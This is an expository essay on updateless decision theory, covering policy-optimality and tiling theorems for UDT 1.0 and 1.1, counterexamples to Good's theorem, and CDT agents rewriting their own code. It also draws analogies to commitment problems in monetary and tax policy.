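Cases like these show which norms conflict. In Bomb, you cannot both follow Guaranteed Payoffs and carry out the ex ante optimal policy. Someone who thinks it rational to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker purely because paying was the best policy must also take Left in Bomb or find a relevant difference between the cases. The size of the loss is not obviously such a difference, since the calculation of the best policy already includes it. Yet many people who would pay $1,000 in the city would refuse to burn. They may never have accepted the general principle, or horror at the bomb may be overwhelming their judgement of it. More gruesome examples will not help us determine which explanation is right.

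The cases can't show what agents are able to do, because their authors decide this in advance. Kavka stipulates that you don't always keep promises to yourself, and Mele gives Ted intentions that last. In Bomb, the predictor can be near-perfect only if people have settled dispositions for her to discover, and in Schmied's version the character's hand stops short of the box because Schmied wrote the story that way. DiGiovanni struggles to imagine leaving $1,000 on the table, and Schmied is confident that such commitments are possible, but each view is one person's forecast about himself.

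Agreement on whether following through is rational would not settle whether an agent can do it. A person might be convinced that paying is rational and still keep the money, or think it irrational and pay out of pride. To find out what an agent can do, we have to examine how it is built or watch what it does when payment is due.

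## Theorems on when an updateless policy is best and stable

Two mathematical results support updateless choice. The first is that no policy is better, by the agent's own prior, than the one an updateless agent selects. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The second is that, under certain conditions, such an agent never gains by changing how it chooses. No proof of this was published until 2025, and the proofs are about agents far more capable than any real one.

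### Why no updateful agent does better from the prior

Take any updateful agent and list what it would do after each observation it might make. That list is itself a policy, $\pi_u$. An updateless agent with the same prior picks the best of all policies, $\pi_u$ included, so

$$E[\,U\mid\pi^*\,]=\max_{\pi}E[\,U\mid\pi\,]\;\ge\;E[\,U\mid\pi_u\,].$$

The argument assumes that the agent can compare every policy and that the world responds only to what agents would do, not to how they decide. The second assumption would fail if someone fined people for being updateless, and agents who update could then do better.

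The two agents do equally well when the value of a policy splits into parts, one for each observation, that the agent can maximise separately. The value doesn't split this way in transparent Newcomb, because what you see depends on what you would do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates the resulting loss. In its version, the predictor is right 99% of the time and puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects you to take just that box when you see the million there. If the box is empty, you are free to take the $1,000.

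| What you do on seeing the million | Chance that it is there | Payoff if it is there | Payoff if it isn't | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 1% | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the second box alone | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

An updateful agent takes both boxes. It gets $1,000 more than an updateless agent when the million is there and the same amount when it isn't, but it averages $979,010 less because it finds the million 1% of the time instead of 99%.

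Comparing whole policies doesn't help an agent that has already updated. If it compares them after seeing the million in the box, the box is full under every policy it considers, so it still takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observations.

When there is nothing to observe, updating makes no difference. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an exact copy of you choose separately whether to cooperate. You both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each of you does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An EDT agent cooperates, because its cooperating is evidence that its twin will too, and a CDT agent defects. Neither would change its choice if it became updateless, so giving up updating does not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT.

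### Good's theorem and its failure

An updateful agent does so badly in transparent Newcomb that it would rather not see into the boxes. This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

Suppose $10 is under one of two cups, and each is equally likely. If you choose without looking, either cup is worth $5 to you. If you look first, you always choose the right one and get $10. In general, let $e$ range over the things you might learn. Then

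$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,E[\,U\mid a,e\,]\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[\,U\mid a,e\,].$$

On the left you choose the same act for every case, and on the right you choose the best act for each case separately. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) compares this to a table of numbers, where no single act's total can exceed the sum you get by adding the largest number from each case.

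*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states of the world, its plans must be consistent with its later choices, and its probabilities must add up to one, even over infinitely many possibilities. A predictor who responds to what the agent will do after learning breaks the first condition. The inequality uses the same $P(e)$ on both sides, but the probability of $e$ may be quite different for an agent who is going to look than for one who isn't.

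Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* discusses a case of this kind, Newcomb Revelation, which is the ordinary Newcomb problem except that you may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that follows EDT and declines to look takes one box and expects $990,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this, so it expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

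Schwarz traces the error to the right-hand side of the inequality. Someone convinced that they will not look and will take one box is nearly certain that the opaque box is full. Using that probability gives looking an expected value of almost $1,001,000, which is absurd because people who look will usually find the box empty. Brian Skyrms argued in 1990 that the proof can be patched by treating the states as hypotheses about what causally depends on what. Pruss (2026) extends the theorem from learning a fact to performing an experiment, but assumes that the case is unlike Newcomb's problem.

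More generally, Ahmed and Salow think in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing this. An EDT agent that looks into the opaque box takes both boxes whatever it finds, so on this advice it has no reason to look.

An updateless agent has no reason to avoid free information, provided no one reacts to the looking itself. After looking, it can still follow any policy it could have followed without looking, by responding in the same way to everything it might see. Its best available policy is therefore at least as good as before. In Newcomb Revelation, for example, an updateless agent can look into the opaque box and still take only that box.

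### One action at a time or the whole policy

Dai's original theory and its revision now go by the names UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define both. Let $p$ be the agent's prior and $A_o$ the actions available after observation $o$. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a\in A_o}E_p[\,U\mid \pi^*(o)=a\,].$$

The agent waits until it observes $o$, and then asks how good it would be, judged from the prior, if it were to respond to $o$ with $a$. UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together:

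$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}E_p[\,U\mid \pi^*=\pi\,].$$

A game with two buttons shows the difference between them. You ask an agent to press red or green, erase its memory of this, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice.

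UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does on the other turn. If it assigns probability g to pressing green there, then pressing green now is worth $10g and pressing red is worth $5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below one third. If g is below one third on both turns, it presses red twice and collects $5, and its expectation that it would probably press red turns out to be correct. This happens only because it can tell the turns apart. If both turns looked the same to it, they would count as one observation with one response, and it would press green.

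UDT 1.1 avoids the trap but has to search far more options than UDT 1.0. If an agent has two possible actions after each of 30 possible observations, UDT 1.1 has more than a billion policies to compare, while UDT 1.0 compares only two actions when an observation arrives.

### When an updateless agent has no wish to change itself

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. They want tiling results because AI designers need safeguards that a system won't choose to remove. CDT does not tile, because a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would modify itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction.

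Updateless agents seemed likely to do better, since they already act as if they had made every worthwhile commitment. But Demski acknowledged in *in defense of open minded udt* knowing of no theorem that showed this. A reader objected in the comments that an agent's later choice may be correlated with facts that its earlier choice has no bearing on, so the earlier self might not want to leave the decision to the later one. The reply was that such arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent tiles.

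The proofs in *Understanding Trust* pair every act of self-modification with an imitation of it. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to, without any onlooker being able to tell, and then behave as the rewired robot would have. If we replace every self-modification in a policy with its imitation, we get the policy's effective policy, which has the same outward behaviour but contains no self-modification.

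For UDT 1.1, Policy Fairness alone is enough to ensure that no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy that doesn't self-modify. Policy Fairness requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The world may punish an agent for walking east, but not for having its code in C++ rather than Python. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that behaves identically without self-modifying, so by Policy Fairness the two are equally good.

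Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, and no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want theorems that cover agents that cannot predict their successors' decisions in detail. UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each response only after the observation arrives.

Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, taken alone, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. This excludes the button game, where pressing green twice is the better policy but a single press of green can look worse than red. The proof uses the agent's effective policy, which is as good as its actual policy and contains no self-modifications. By Policy Coordination, each action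 in the effective policy looks at least as good as the agent's actual action. But the assumption comes close to stipulating that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

A further theorem replaces both assumptions with five others. In their names, "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
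| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not another self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modification is worth exactly as much as imitating it while already having the response it would have forced. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Suppose the agent knows only that it will pick its other response by working out the best pair of responses. It expects to do at least as well as it would with the best pair it could name. |
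| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the other response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose. |

By Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as an ordinary act combined with a particular response elsewhere, so it cannot be worth more than the best pair of responses. Given the next two assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well if its other response is the one that looks best on its own. By the last assumption, it knows it will choose that way, so it has no reason to force the response now by self-modifying.

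An appendix reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. Faith in Argmax applies the earlier requirement to one response at a time, even when the agent already knows another of its responses. Under Naive Action Coordination, the agent doesn't expect that learning one of its responses would change which other response is best. This condition also fails in the button game, because an agent that learned it would press red on one turn should press red on the other.

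Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are far from applying to real agents. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also assign probabilities to its own probabilities, and the method they cite for doing this without contradiction is not computationally feasible. They think the severe limit on self-modification could be relaxed but not removed, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. They say even the improved theorems they hope for would be "still woefully unrealistic".

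The theorems also establish less than the word "stable" might suggest. The proofs don't require the prior to be accurate, so an agent with absurd beliefs would have no more reason to abandon the recommended policy than one with accurate beliefs. The theorems also show only that self-modification is never strictly better, so an agent could still modify itself if it were indifferent between doing so and not.

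### A later attempt to weaken the assumptions

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge the value of the best pair of responses by some amount $\varepsilon$. Carrying this error through the original proof shows that a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary act by at most $\varepsilon$. If the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from its rewards, its average error shrinks to zero. The follow-up treats mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure similarly.

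This removes the need to know the value of an unknown choice exactly, but the first version of the result also assumes that the agent's response to one observation provides no evidence about its response to another. The follow-up gives an example in which this assumption fails. One act earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's response to a second observation, and another act earns 0.8 or 0.1. The first act is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent's other response is bad whenever it takes the first act and good whenever it takes the second, it expects 0.2 from the first act and 0.8 from the second. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the prediction in the role of the other response. Correlations like this are hard to rule out when one procedure produces both responses.

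This version also requires one act to be best whatever the other response is, which is false in the button game. The follow-up offers two ways to do without independence. One is to settle for the best result among situations where the act the agent actually takes would be best whatever its other response was. This approach still excludes the button game, and the agent may miss the best result overall.

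Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It would then discover that pressing green twice pays $10. But this method needs a long series of similar decisions whose rewards stay the same on average, and many of the cases that divide philosophers happen only once. For example, an agent facing Bomb can't try Left to see how it turns out. All versions still allow a self-modification to change only one response, and the follow-up lists weakening this rule as an open question.

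### Reaching the same policy while still updating

An agent that updates might also reach the ex ante optimal policy by revising its beliefs about where it is. Suppose a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it might be the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. With even odds of being the simulation, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation. Taking one box is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

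In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this idea extends. A predictor that is right only 75% of the time already complicates it. We could picture this predictor tossing a coin, filling the box at random after heads and simulating you after tails. You then choose once after heads but twice after tails, and philosophers disagree about whether your probability of being the simulation should be a quarter or a third. Cooper and colleagues build on the second answer, which gives every expected copy of you equal weight.

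Cooper and colleagues then drop the need for actual simulations. The agent instead assigns some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. They prove that if this dependence is differentiable, CDT combined with suitable beliefs about location endorses every ex ante optimal policy. Differentiable means roughly that a tiny change in how likely the agent is to do something has a proportionately tiny effect on what the predictor or twin does. Here, CDT endorses a policy if an agent that expects to follow it sees nothing to gain from departing from it at any single decision.

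CDT can endorse bad policies along with the best one. In the main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each occasion she acts as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. Across both occasions there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

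| How often Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff from the prior | Does CDT endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 88% of the time | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| Never | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |

A causal reasoner with these beliefs can follow the best policy, but if it expects to follow the worst one, it has no reason to switch from that either. It still needs a way to settle on the best policy. An updateless agent does this by comparing policies directly.

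If the dependence has jumps, the method can fail altogether. A predictor would create a jump if it filled the box only for people who were certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about location lead CDT to endorse the only ex ante optimal policy. Beliefs are reasonable if the agent allows that it may be any exact copy of itself that might exist, and rules out being anywhere it could not be.

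### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

An updateless agent with a poor prior would benefit from learning something before it acts, and Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when such an agent can learn. Omega tosses a biased coin, asks you for $10 if it lands heads, and pays you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid after heads. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts.

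Suppose that if the final toss lands tails, Omega considers what you would have done had it landed heads after the same practice tosses. If you give heads a probability of $h$ after those practice tosses, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when $h$ is below 10/11. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ practice tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After nine heads in nine tosses, it is exactly 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, and you should refuse. An updateless agent therefore uses the practice tosses just as an updateful observer would before seeing the final toss.

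Now suppose Omega instead works out your overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen, and pays you the $100 after tails with that probability. Being willing to pay after ten straight heads then improves your chance of a reward whatever the practice tosses turn out to be. If such a run has probability p, your willingness costs at most $10p on average and brings in ½ × $100p = $50p. The best policy is therefore to pay whatever you have seen, even after a hundred heads, when you can be nearly certain that the coin favours heads and that you would be giving money away.

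UDT 1.1 responds to the practice tosses in the first case and ignores them in the second because Omega does the same. If an agent could use everything it learned except where ignoring it would lead to better results, a bad prior would harm it much less.

### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Real agents are also uncertain about mathematics, because they cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with an even digit in place of heads and the original stakes of $100 and $1,000. If you haven't worked out the digit, you might give each possibility a probability of one half, and the policy of paying is again worth $450. (You would want some assurance that Omega didn't pick this digit because it was even.)

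Unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit could not have been different. An agent with unlimited computing power would have given no weight to the world in which Omega pays. An agent that is updateless about mathematics therefore acts on probabilities that enough thought would have eliminated, and cares about worlds that turn out to be contradictory.

Researchers usually call this "logical uncertainty", though *Seeking Collaborators*, in which Demski describes this research, suggests that "computational uncertainty" would have been clearer. Demski favours logical induction, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It avoids the inconsistencies that a gambler with limited computing power could exploit indefinitely, but not all others.

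This makes the agent's starting beliefs a problem for updateless theory. Demski and colleagues observe that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. Suppose a newly started agent assigns a 95% probability to the digit being even. With $100 at stake against $1,000, paying is again worthwhile only if that probability is below 10/11, or about 91%, so the agent's best policy is to refuse. If it had started at 50%, its best policy would have been to pay. Neither probability is based on any calculation, yet an updateless agent would follow its starting beliefs no matter what it later worked out.

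Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to treat the results of its own thinking as it treats the practice tosses, using them wherever that is an advantage, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. Thinking changes an agent's beliefs without giving it a new observation, so they propose that a policy should assign an action to each complete state of belief. But a statement that lists all of the agent's current probabilities is far longer than any statement it currently assigns a probability to. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has suggested a way around the length problem, but other problems remain. Demski had earlier worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors, but *Understanding Trust* describes that version as not very good, and it produced no theorem about self-modification.

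### Learning against keeping a strategic advantage

Even with better starting beliefs, an agent would still have to decide how much to work out before it settles on a policy. If it expects to play Omega's game with pi, it has a reason to settle its policy before computing the digit. Once it knows that the digit is even, paying looks like a pure loss, and it no longer acts for the benefit of the self that would have found an odd digit. An agent that computes the digit first in this way gives up the $450. If the game has a one in a thousand chance of taking place, committing first is worth 45 cents, and knowing the digit could easily be worth more than that for other purposes. The agent faces the same choice about every other fact it might work out.

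An ideal updateless agent can learn the digit and act on it only where its policy requires, as with the free look in Newcomb Revelation. It would answer a quiz question about pi correctly and still pay Omega. Defenders of the theory conclude that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, and they are right about an agent that has already settled its whole policy.

A real agent has to choose its policy at some point, and before then it cannot list the situations it will meet or how a given fact will matter in each. It also cannot learn everything first and then decide which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would just be following a policy from a time when it knew less.

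Learning therefore has a strategic disadvantage, but committing early means relying on beliefs the agent has barely examined. The disadvantage grows when other agents respond to what they expect the agent to do, since each agent may then hurry to commit before it understands the situation. An agent can compromise by updating on some facts and staying updateless about others, but nobody has found a general rule for choosing which facts to update on. That choice depends on the situations the agent expects to face, and so on the same early beliefs that made committing risky.

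## Models of committing all at once or by degrees

An agent that wants to become updateless has to start from the beliefs it holds when it begins. It could change its whole way of making choices in one step, take on a few commitments at a time, or gradually get better at keeping them. Decision theorists have mostly studied the single step. Economists have studied partial commitment by governments, firms and savers, but their models don't refer to updateless theory, and any comparison with it goes beyond what the economists claim.

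### Rewriting everything at once

Suppose that on Tuesday a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite its own code. On Thursday it will play Newcomb's game with a predictor who uses a scan of the agent's code and is right 99% of the time. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a similar example.

If the scan takes place on Wednesday, the predictor will read whatever the agent wrote on Tuesday. The rewriting helps cause the prediction, so the agent rewrites itself to take one box. If the scan took place on Monday, nothing the agent writes can affect the prediction. In that case, let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the million being in the box.

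| What the agent writes on Tuesday | Value if the scan is on Wednesday | Value by CDT if the scan was on Monday | What such agents win on average after a Monday scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $11,000 |

After a Monday scan, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever $p$ is, so the agent rewrites itself to take both, even though it doesn't think Monday's predictor knows less about it. A good enough predictor can work out on Monday what the agent will write on Tuesday, so the agent usually finds the box empty. Timing matters in the same way if the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish clone. It will cooperate with a clone made after the rewriting and defect against one made before, even though the older clone rewrites itself in exactly the same way.

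One general instruction covers every problem the agent will meet, so it doesn't have to foresee them. Arbital describes the result as logical decision theory (the family of theories that includes FDT) for correlations that arise after the agent rewrites itself, and CDT for earlier ones. Defenders of logical decision theory call whatever a CDT agent would turn itself into "Son-of-CDT".

An external commitment is less reliable. Before the scan, an ordinary CDT agent might pay $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. When choosing, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. It would end up with $800. The agent that rewrote itself would not later want to undo its commitment.

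### What the agent turns into

A CDT agent that wants money would still include the date, even though it can see that agents that take one box regardless of when the scan took place end up richer. The argument for leaving the date out relies on the correlation between what the agent writes on Tuesday and what the predictor foresaw on Monday, which CDT ignores. An agent persuaded by this argument would already have stopped following CDT. The argument succeeds if the predictor makes a fresh prediction about each new version of the agent, but then the scan no longer predates the rewriting.

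The date of a prediction is only a rough guide, because a CDT agent cares whether the prediction depends causally on the rewriting. If a predictor copied the code on Monday but doesn't study the copy until Friday, the rewriting still can't influence what the predictor finds, so the agent treats this as an old prediction. If the predictor also has Wednesday's scan, the agent's choice depends on whether the predictor uses the copy or the scan, even if both lead to the same forecast.

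The value of the exception for old predictions depends on who holds the agent's old code. In Newcomb's game, the exception looks worth $1,000 to a CDT agent each time it applies. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a predictor who scanned it on Monday, the exception is worth $1, and the agent might not bother to write it. The exception is worth far more to an agent that expects to face Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailer, because paying once the computer virus is out saves at least $50 million. If the blackmailer copied the agent's code on Monday, the agent will keep the exception, and the blackmailer will predict this and release the virus.

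As in the last section, an agent that even slightly suspects it is the predictor's simulation would rewrite itself to take one box. But that suspicion gives it no reason to do so for a predictor that reads its code without running it, so the agent could treat two predictors with the same track record differently.

Whether an EDT agent will commit depends on what it has already observed. Suppose that, before looking into the boxes in transparent Newcomb, it can put $1,001 in escrow and get the money back only if it takes one box. After making the deposit, it would take one box, because taking both would gain it $1,000 but forfeit the $1,001. Making the deposit is therefore strong evidence that the million is there, even if the predictor filled the boxes years ago. In that case a CDT agent would refuse to make the deposit, because it comes too late to affect the prediction. The EDT agent would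 also refuse once it had looked into the boxes.

### One resolution for everything

Schmied recommends that people take a similar step by making a single general resolution, the "great commitment". Schmied thinks making it is beneficial by definition, although you don't yet know what you have agreed to and will have to work that out case by case. Schmied considers ordinary rules and character traits imperfect approximations to it, because they can fail in situations you didn't anticipate when you formed them. Under the great commitment, you instead ask each time what the best commitment would have been.

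Someone who makes this commitment on Tuesday seems to face the same problem as the CDT agent with predictions made on Monday. Schmied replies that humans have practically no such problem, because nobody was predicting their earlier selves closely enough to distinguish a person who was going to make the great commitment from one who was going to adopt FDT. These two people would behave almost identically.

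This argument seems right about people. A friend who lent you money on Monday relied on a general impression of your honesty, which owed little to a resolution you had not yet thought of. You still have the usual reasons to repay the loan, such as conscience and friendship. The argument is weaker for a computer program, because someone may have an exact copy of an earlier version.

A reader of Schmied's post also objected that the commitment would make you updateless only about what you learn afterwards, since a commitment to disregard what you already know would look worse to you when you made it. For example, if you had already worked out that the digit in Omega's game with pi was even, you would have no reason to commit to paying. The reader saw some benefit in this limit, because it avoids strange conclusions like the idea that you can control whether you exist, but thought that in many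 ways the commitment did not go far enough.

If the reader is right, the date of commitment still matters to humans, though for a different reason from the one Schmied dismissed. Your beliefs on the day you commit become the prior that your later choices follow, unless you also let that prior change slowly afterwards.

### Covering more situations or following through more often

An agent can become more updateless by widening the range of situations its commitment covers. For example, it might first commit to paying drivers who rescue it, and only later to paying Omega. It can also keep the range fixed and become more likely to follow through on its commitment.

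If each situation has its own predictor, an agent gains something from every situation it adds to its commitment. An agent that would pay the driver but not Omega survives the desert and misses only the $450 that Omega's game is worth. But when the result depends on several responses together, committing to only some of them can leave the agent worse off. In the button game from the last section, an agent that presses red on both turns gets $5. If it commits to green on one turn and still presses red on the other, it gets nothing.

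Reliability is easier to study with counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent pays the $100 after heads with probability $r$, and Omega knows $r$. If Omega gives the $1,000 after tails with the same probability, the policy is worth

$$\tfrac12(-100r)+\tfrac12(1000r)=450r$$

dollars. Suppose instead that Omega rewards only agents whose $r$ is at least 0.9, and always rewards those.

| Probability of paying ($r$) | Value if Omega rewards with probability $r$ | Value if Omega requires $r$ of at least 0.9 |
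|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $225 | −$25 |
| 0.8 | $360 | −$40 |
| 0.9 | $405 | $455 |
| 1 | $450 | $450 |

With the threshold, an agent that pays 80% of the time loses $40 on average, so it would be better off never paying. An agent that pays 90% of the time gains $455 on average, and always paying would cost it $5 more without increasing its reward.

Some agents would never reach the threshold by small steps. When rewards are proportional, each increase of 0.1 in $r$ earns another $45, so an agent that keeps any change that pays off will become fully reliable. When Omega applies the threshold, each step below it costs another $5, so the same agent would abandon its first step, even though a single jump to 0.9 would have earned it $455. To reach the threshold, it must either foresee the reward or change all at once.

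A softer requirement has a similar effect. If Omega runs ten independent simulations of the agent and rewards it only if it pays in all of them, the policy is worth $500r^{10}-50r$ dollars. This is negative until $r$ reaches about 0.77, and only about 14 dollars at $r=0.8$. If Omega uses a threshold but the agent considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance of meeting it is $r$, and the policy is again worth $450r$ dollars.

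Omega knows how reliable the agent is, but people have to estimate this from its record. If they reward the agent in proportion to an estimate $s$, the policy is worth $500s-50r$ dollars, where $r$ is the agent's actual reliability. An agent that becomes fully reliable overnight, while others still put its reliability at 5%, loses $25 on average. It will do better as they raise their estimate.

### Plans a government will want to abandon

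Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can face such problems even if it is well-meaning and its aims never change. One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose some families would gain $3 million from building there, floods would do $15 million of damage, and a levee to prevent the damage would cost the government $10 million. If the families expected no levee, they would not build, and nobody would lose anything. But once the houses are standing, the levee saves $5 million more than it costs, so the government builds it. The families foresee this and build, and the country as a whole is $7 million worse off.

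The government is playing what Kydland and Prescott called "a game against rational economic agents", whose decisions depend on what they expect it to do later. An updateless government would refuse to build the levee even if it saw houses there. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, what the government would do in that situation affects whether the situation arises. The families need only a fair idea of how governments behave to predict its response.

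A commitment of this kind can still allow different responses to new information. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from "activist" rules, which set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. Both kinds of rule bind the government. An activist rule is a policy in the sense used by updateless theorists.

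Monetary policy shows the temptation at work over time. In the model used by Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, inflation in a given quarter is

$$\pi_t=\kappa x_t+\beta E_t\pi_{t+1}+u_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its efficient level, and $u_t$ is a shock to firms' costs. Expected inflation matters because firms set today's prices partly based on what they expect other firms to charge later. The central bank wants to minimize the discounted sum of $\pi_t^2+\lambda x_t^2$.

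Suppose a shock lasting one quarter would raise inflation by one percentage point if the bank did nothing and expectations did not change. The solution below uses Schaumburg and Tambalotti's main parameters ($\kappa=0.1$, $\beta=0.99$, $\lambda=0.048$).

| | Inflation in the quarter of the shock | Output gap in that quarter | Inflation a quarter later | Output gap a quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
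| Bank decides afresh each quarter | 0.83 | −1.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank keeps to the best plan | 0.64 | −1.33 | −0.23 | −0.85 |

Under the best plan, the bank promises to keep output below the efficient level for a while after the shock has passed. Firms then expect lower inflation and raise prices less now, which reduces the total loss by about 23%. A quarter later, the promise has already restrained price increases. The bank could then end the recession immediately and have stable prices, but the plan requires it to keep output 0.85% below the efficient level.

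### Acting on a plan from the distant past

Even a central bank that can bind itself will exploit the public's existing expectations once if it chooses the best plan from today onwards, because that plan takes those expectations as given. It will then promise to behave well in future. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* describes such a plan as "strategically incoherent", because it gives the bank an incentive to depart from it in every later period. The same problem arises in taxation. Investors have already built their factories, so the best new plan may tax them heavily now and promise low taxes later. A government that drew up a new plan every year would repeat the first-year policy each time.

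Woodford (1999), in *Commentary*, proposed that central banks adopt a "timeless perspective" instead. The bank does what it would have wished to commit itself to long ago, given everything that has happened since. In the model above, a bank following the best plan keeps inflation at

$$\pi_t=-\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}(x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

A bank that makes a new plan replaces $x_{t-1}$ with zero in its first quarter, as though nobody had made any promises. Woodford's bank uses the actual value, so it continues the policy the public already expected. Schaumburg and Tambalotti point out that if every new head of the bank reasoned this way, changes of leadership would have no effect on policy.

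The timeless perspective is close to updateless choice, and it avoids the CDT agent's problem with its adoption date. A bank that adopts this perspective on Tuesday respects expectations that people formed on Monday, though it can no longer influence them. The bank may also be following a plan that nobody made. The similarity to updateless choice doesn't show that a bank could sustain the policy, since the bank gives up a gain available on the first day.

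The timeless perspective appears to perform well on average. *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* found that it did at least as well as deciding afresh in every case examined. But judging policies from a distant past date doesn't single out one best policy. According to *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective*, choosing the timeless policy with the best long-run average may lead to a better one than Woodford's. Updateless agents must similarly choose which prior to judge from.

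### Promises that hold only with some probability

Schaumburg and Tambalotti studied how much a central bank gains if it can commit only for a while, an arrangement they call "quasi commitment". Each quarter there is a fixed probability that a new central banker takes over, drops the predecessor's plan and makes a new one. The public knows this probability and allows for it, so the bank can't fool people on average. If the probability is one, the bank decides afresh every quarter, and if it is zero, the first plan lasts forever.

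Limited commitment can secure most of the gain from full commitment. With the parameters above, plans that last six quarters on average secure 75% of that gain, and plans that last 14 quarters secure 90%. These figures depend on the bank's aims. If the bank gives output the same weight as inflation, it needs plans of 19 quarters to secure 75%, though eight quarters are enough for half.

In *Loose Commitment*, Debortoli and Nunes applied the same idea to taxes and got a very different result. In their model, the government can tax capital or labour. If it always keeps its promises, it doesn't tax capital in the long run, because people who expect the tax will invest less. If it never keeps them, it taxes capital at about 19%, because the capital has already been invested. When it keeps its promises with a probability of 0.75 each year, so that a plan lasts four years on average, the rate is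 still 13%. At that probability, the quantities in the model, taken together, move only about 31% of the way from their values under no commitment to their values under full commitment.

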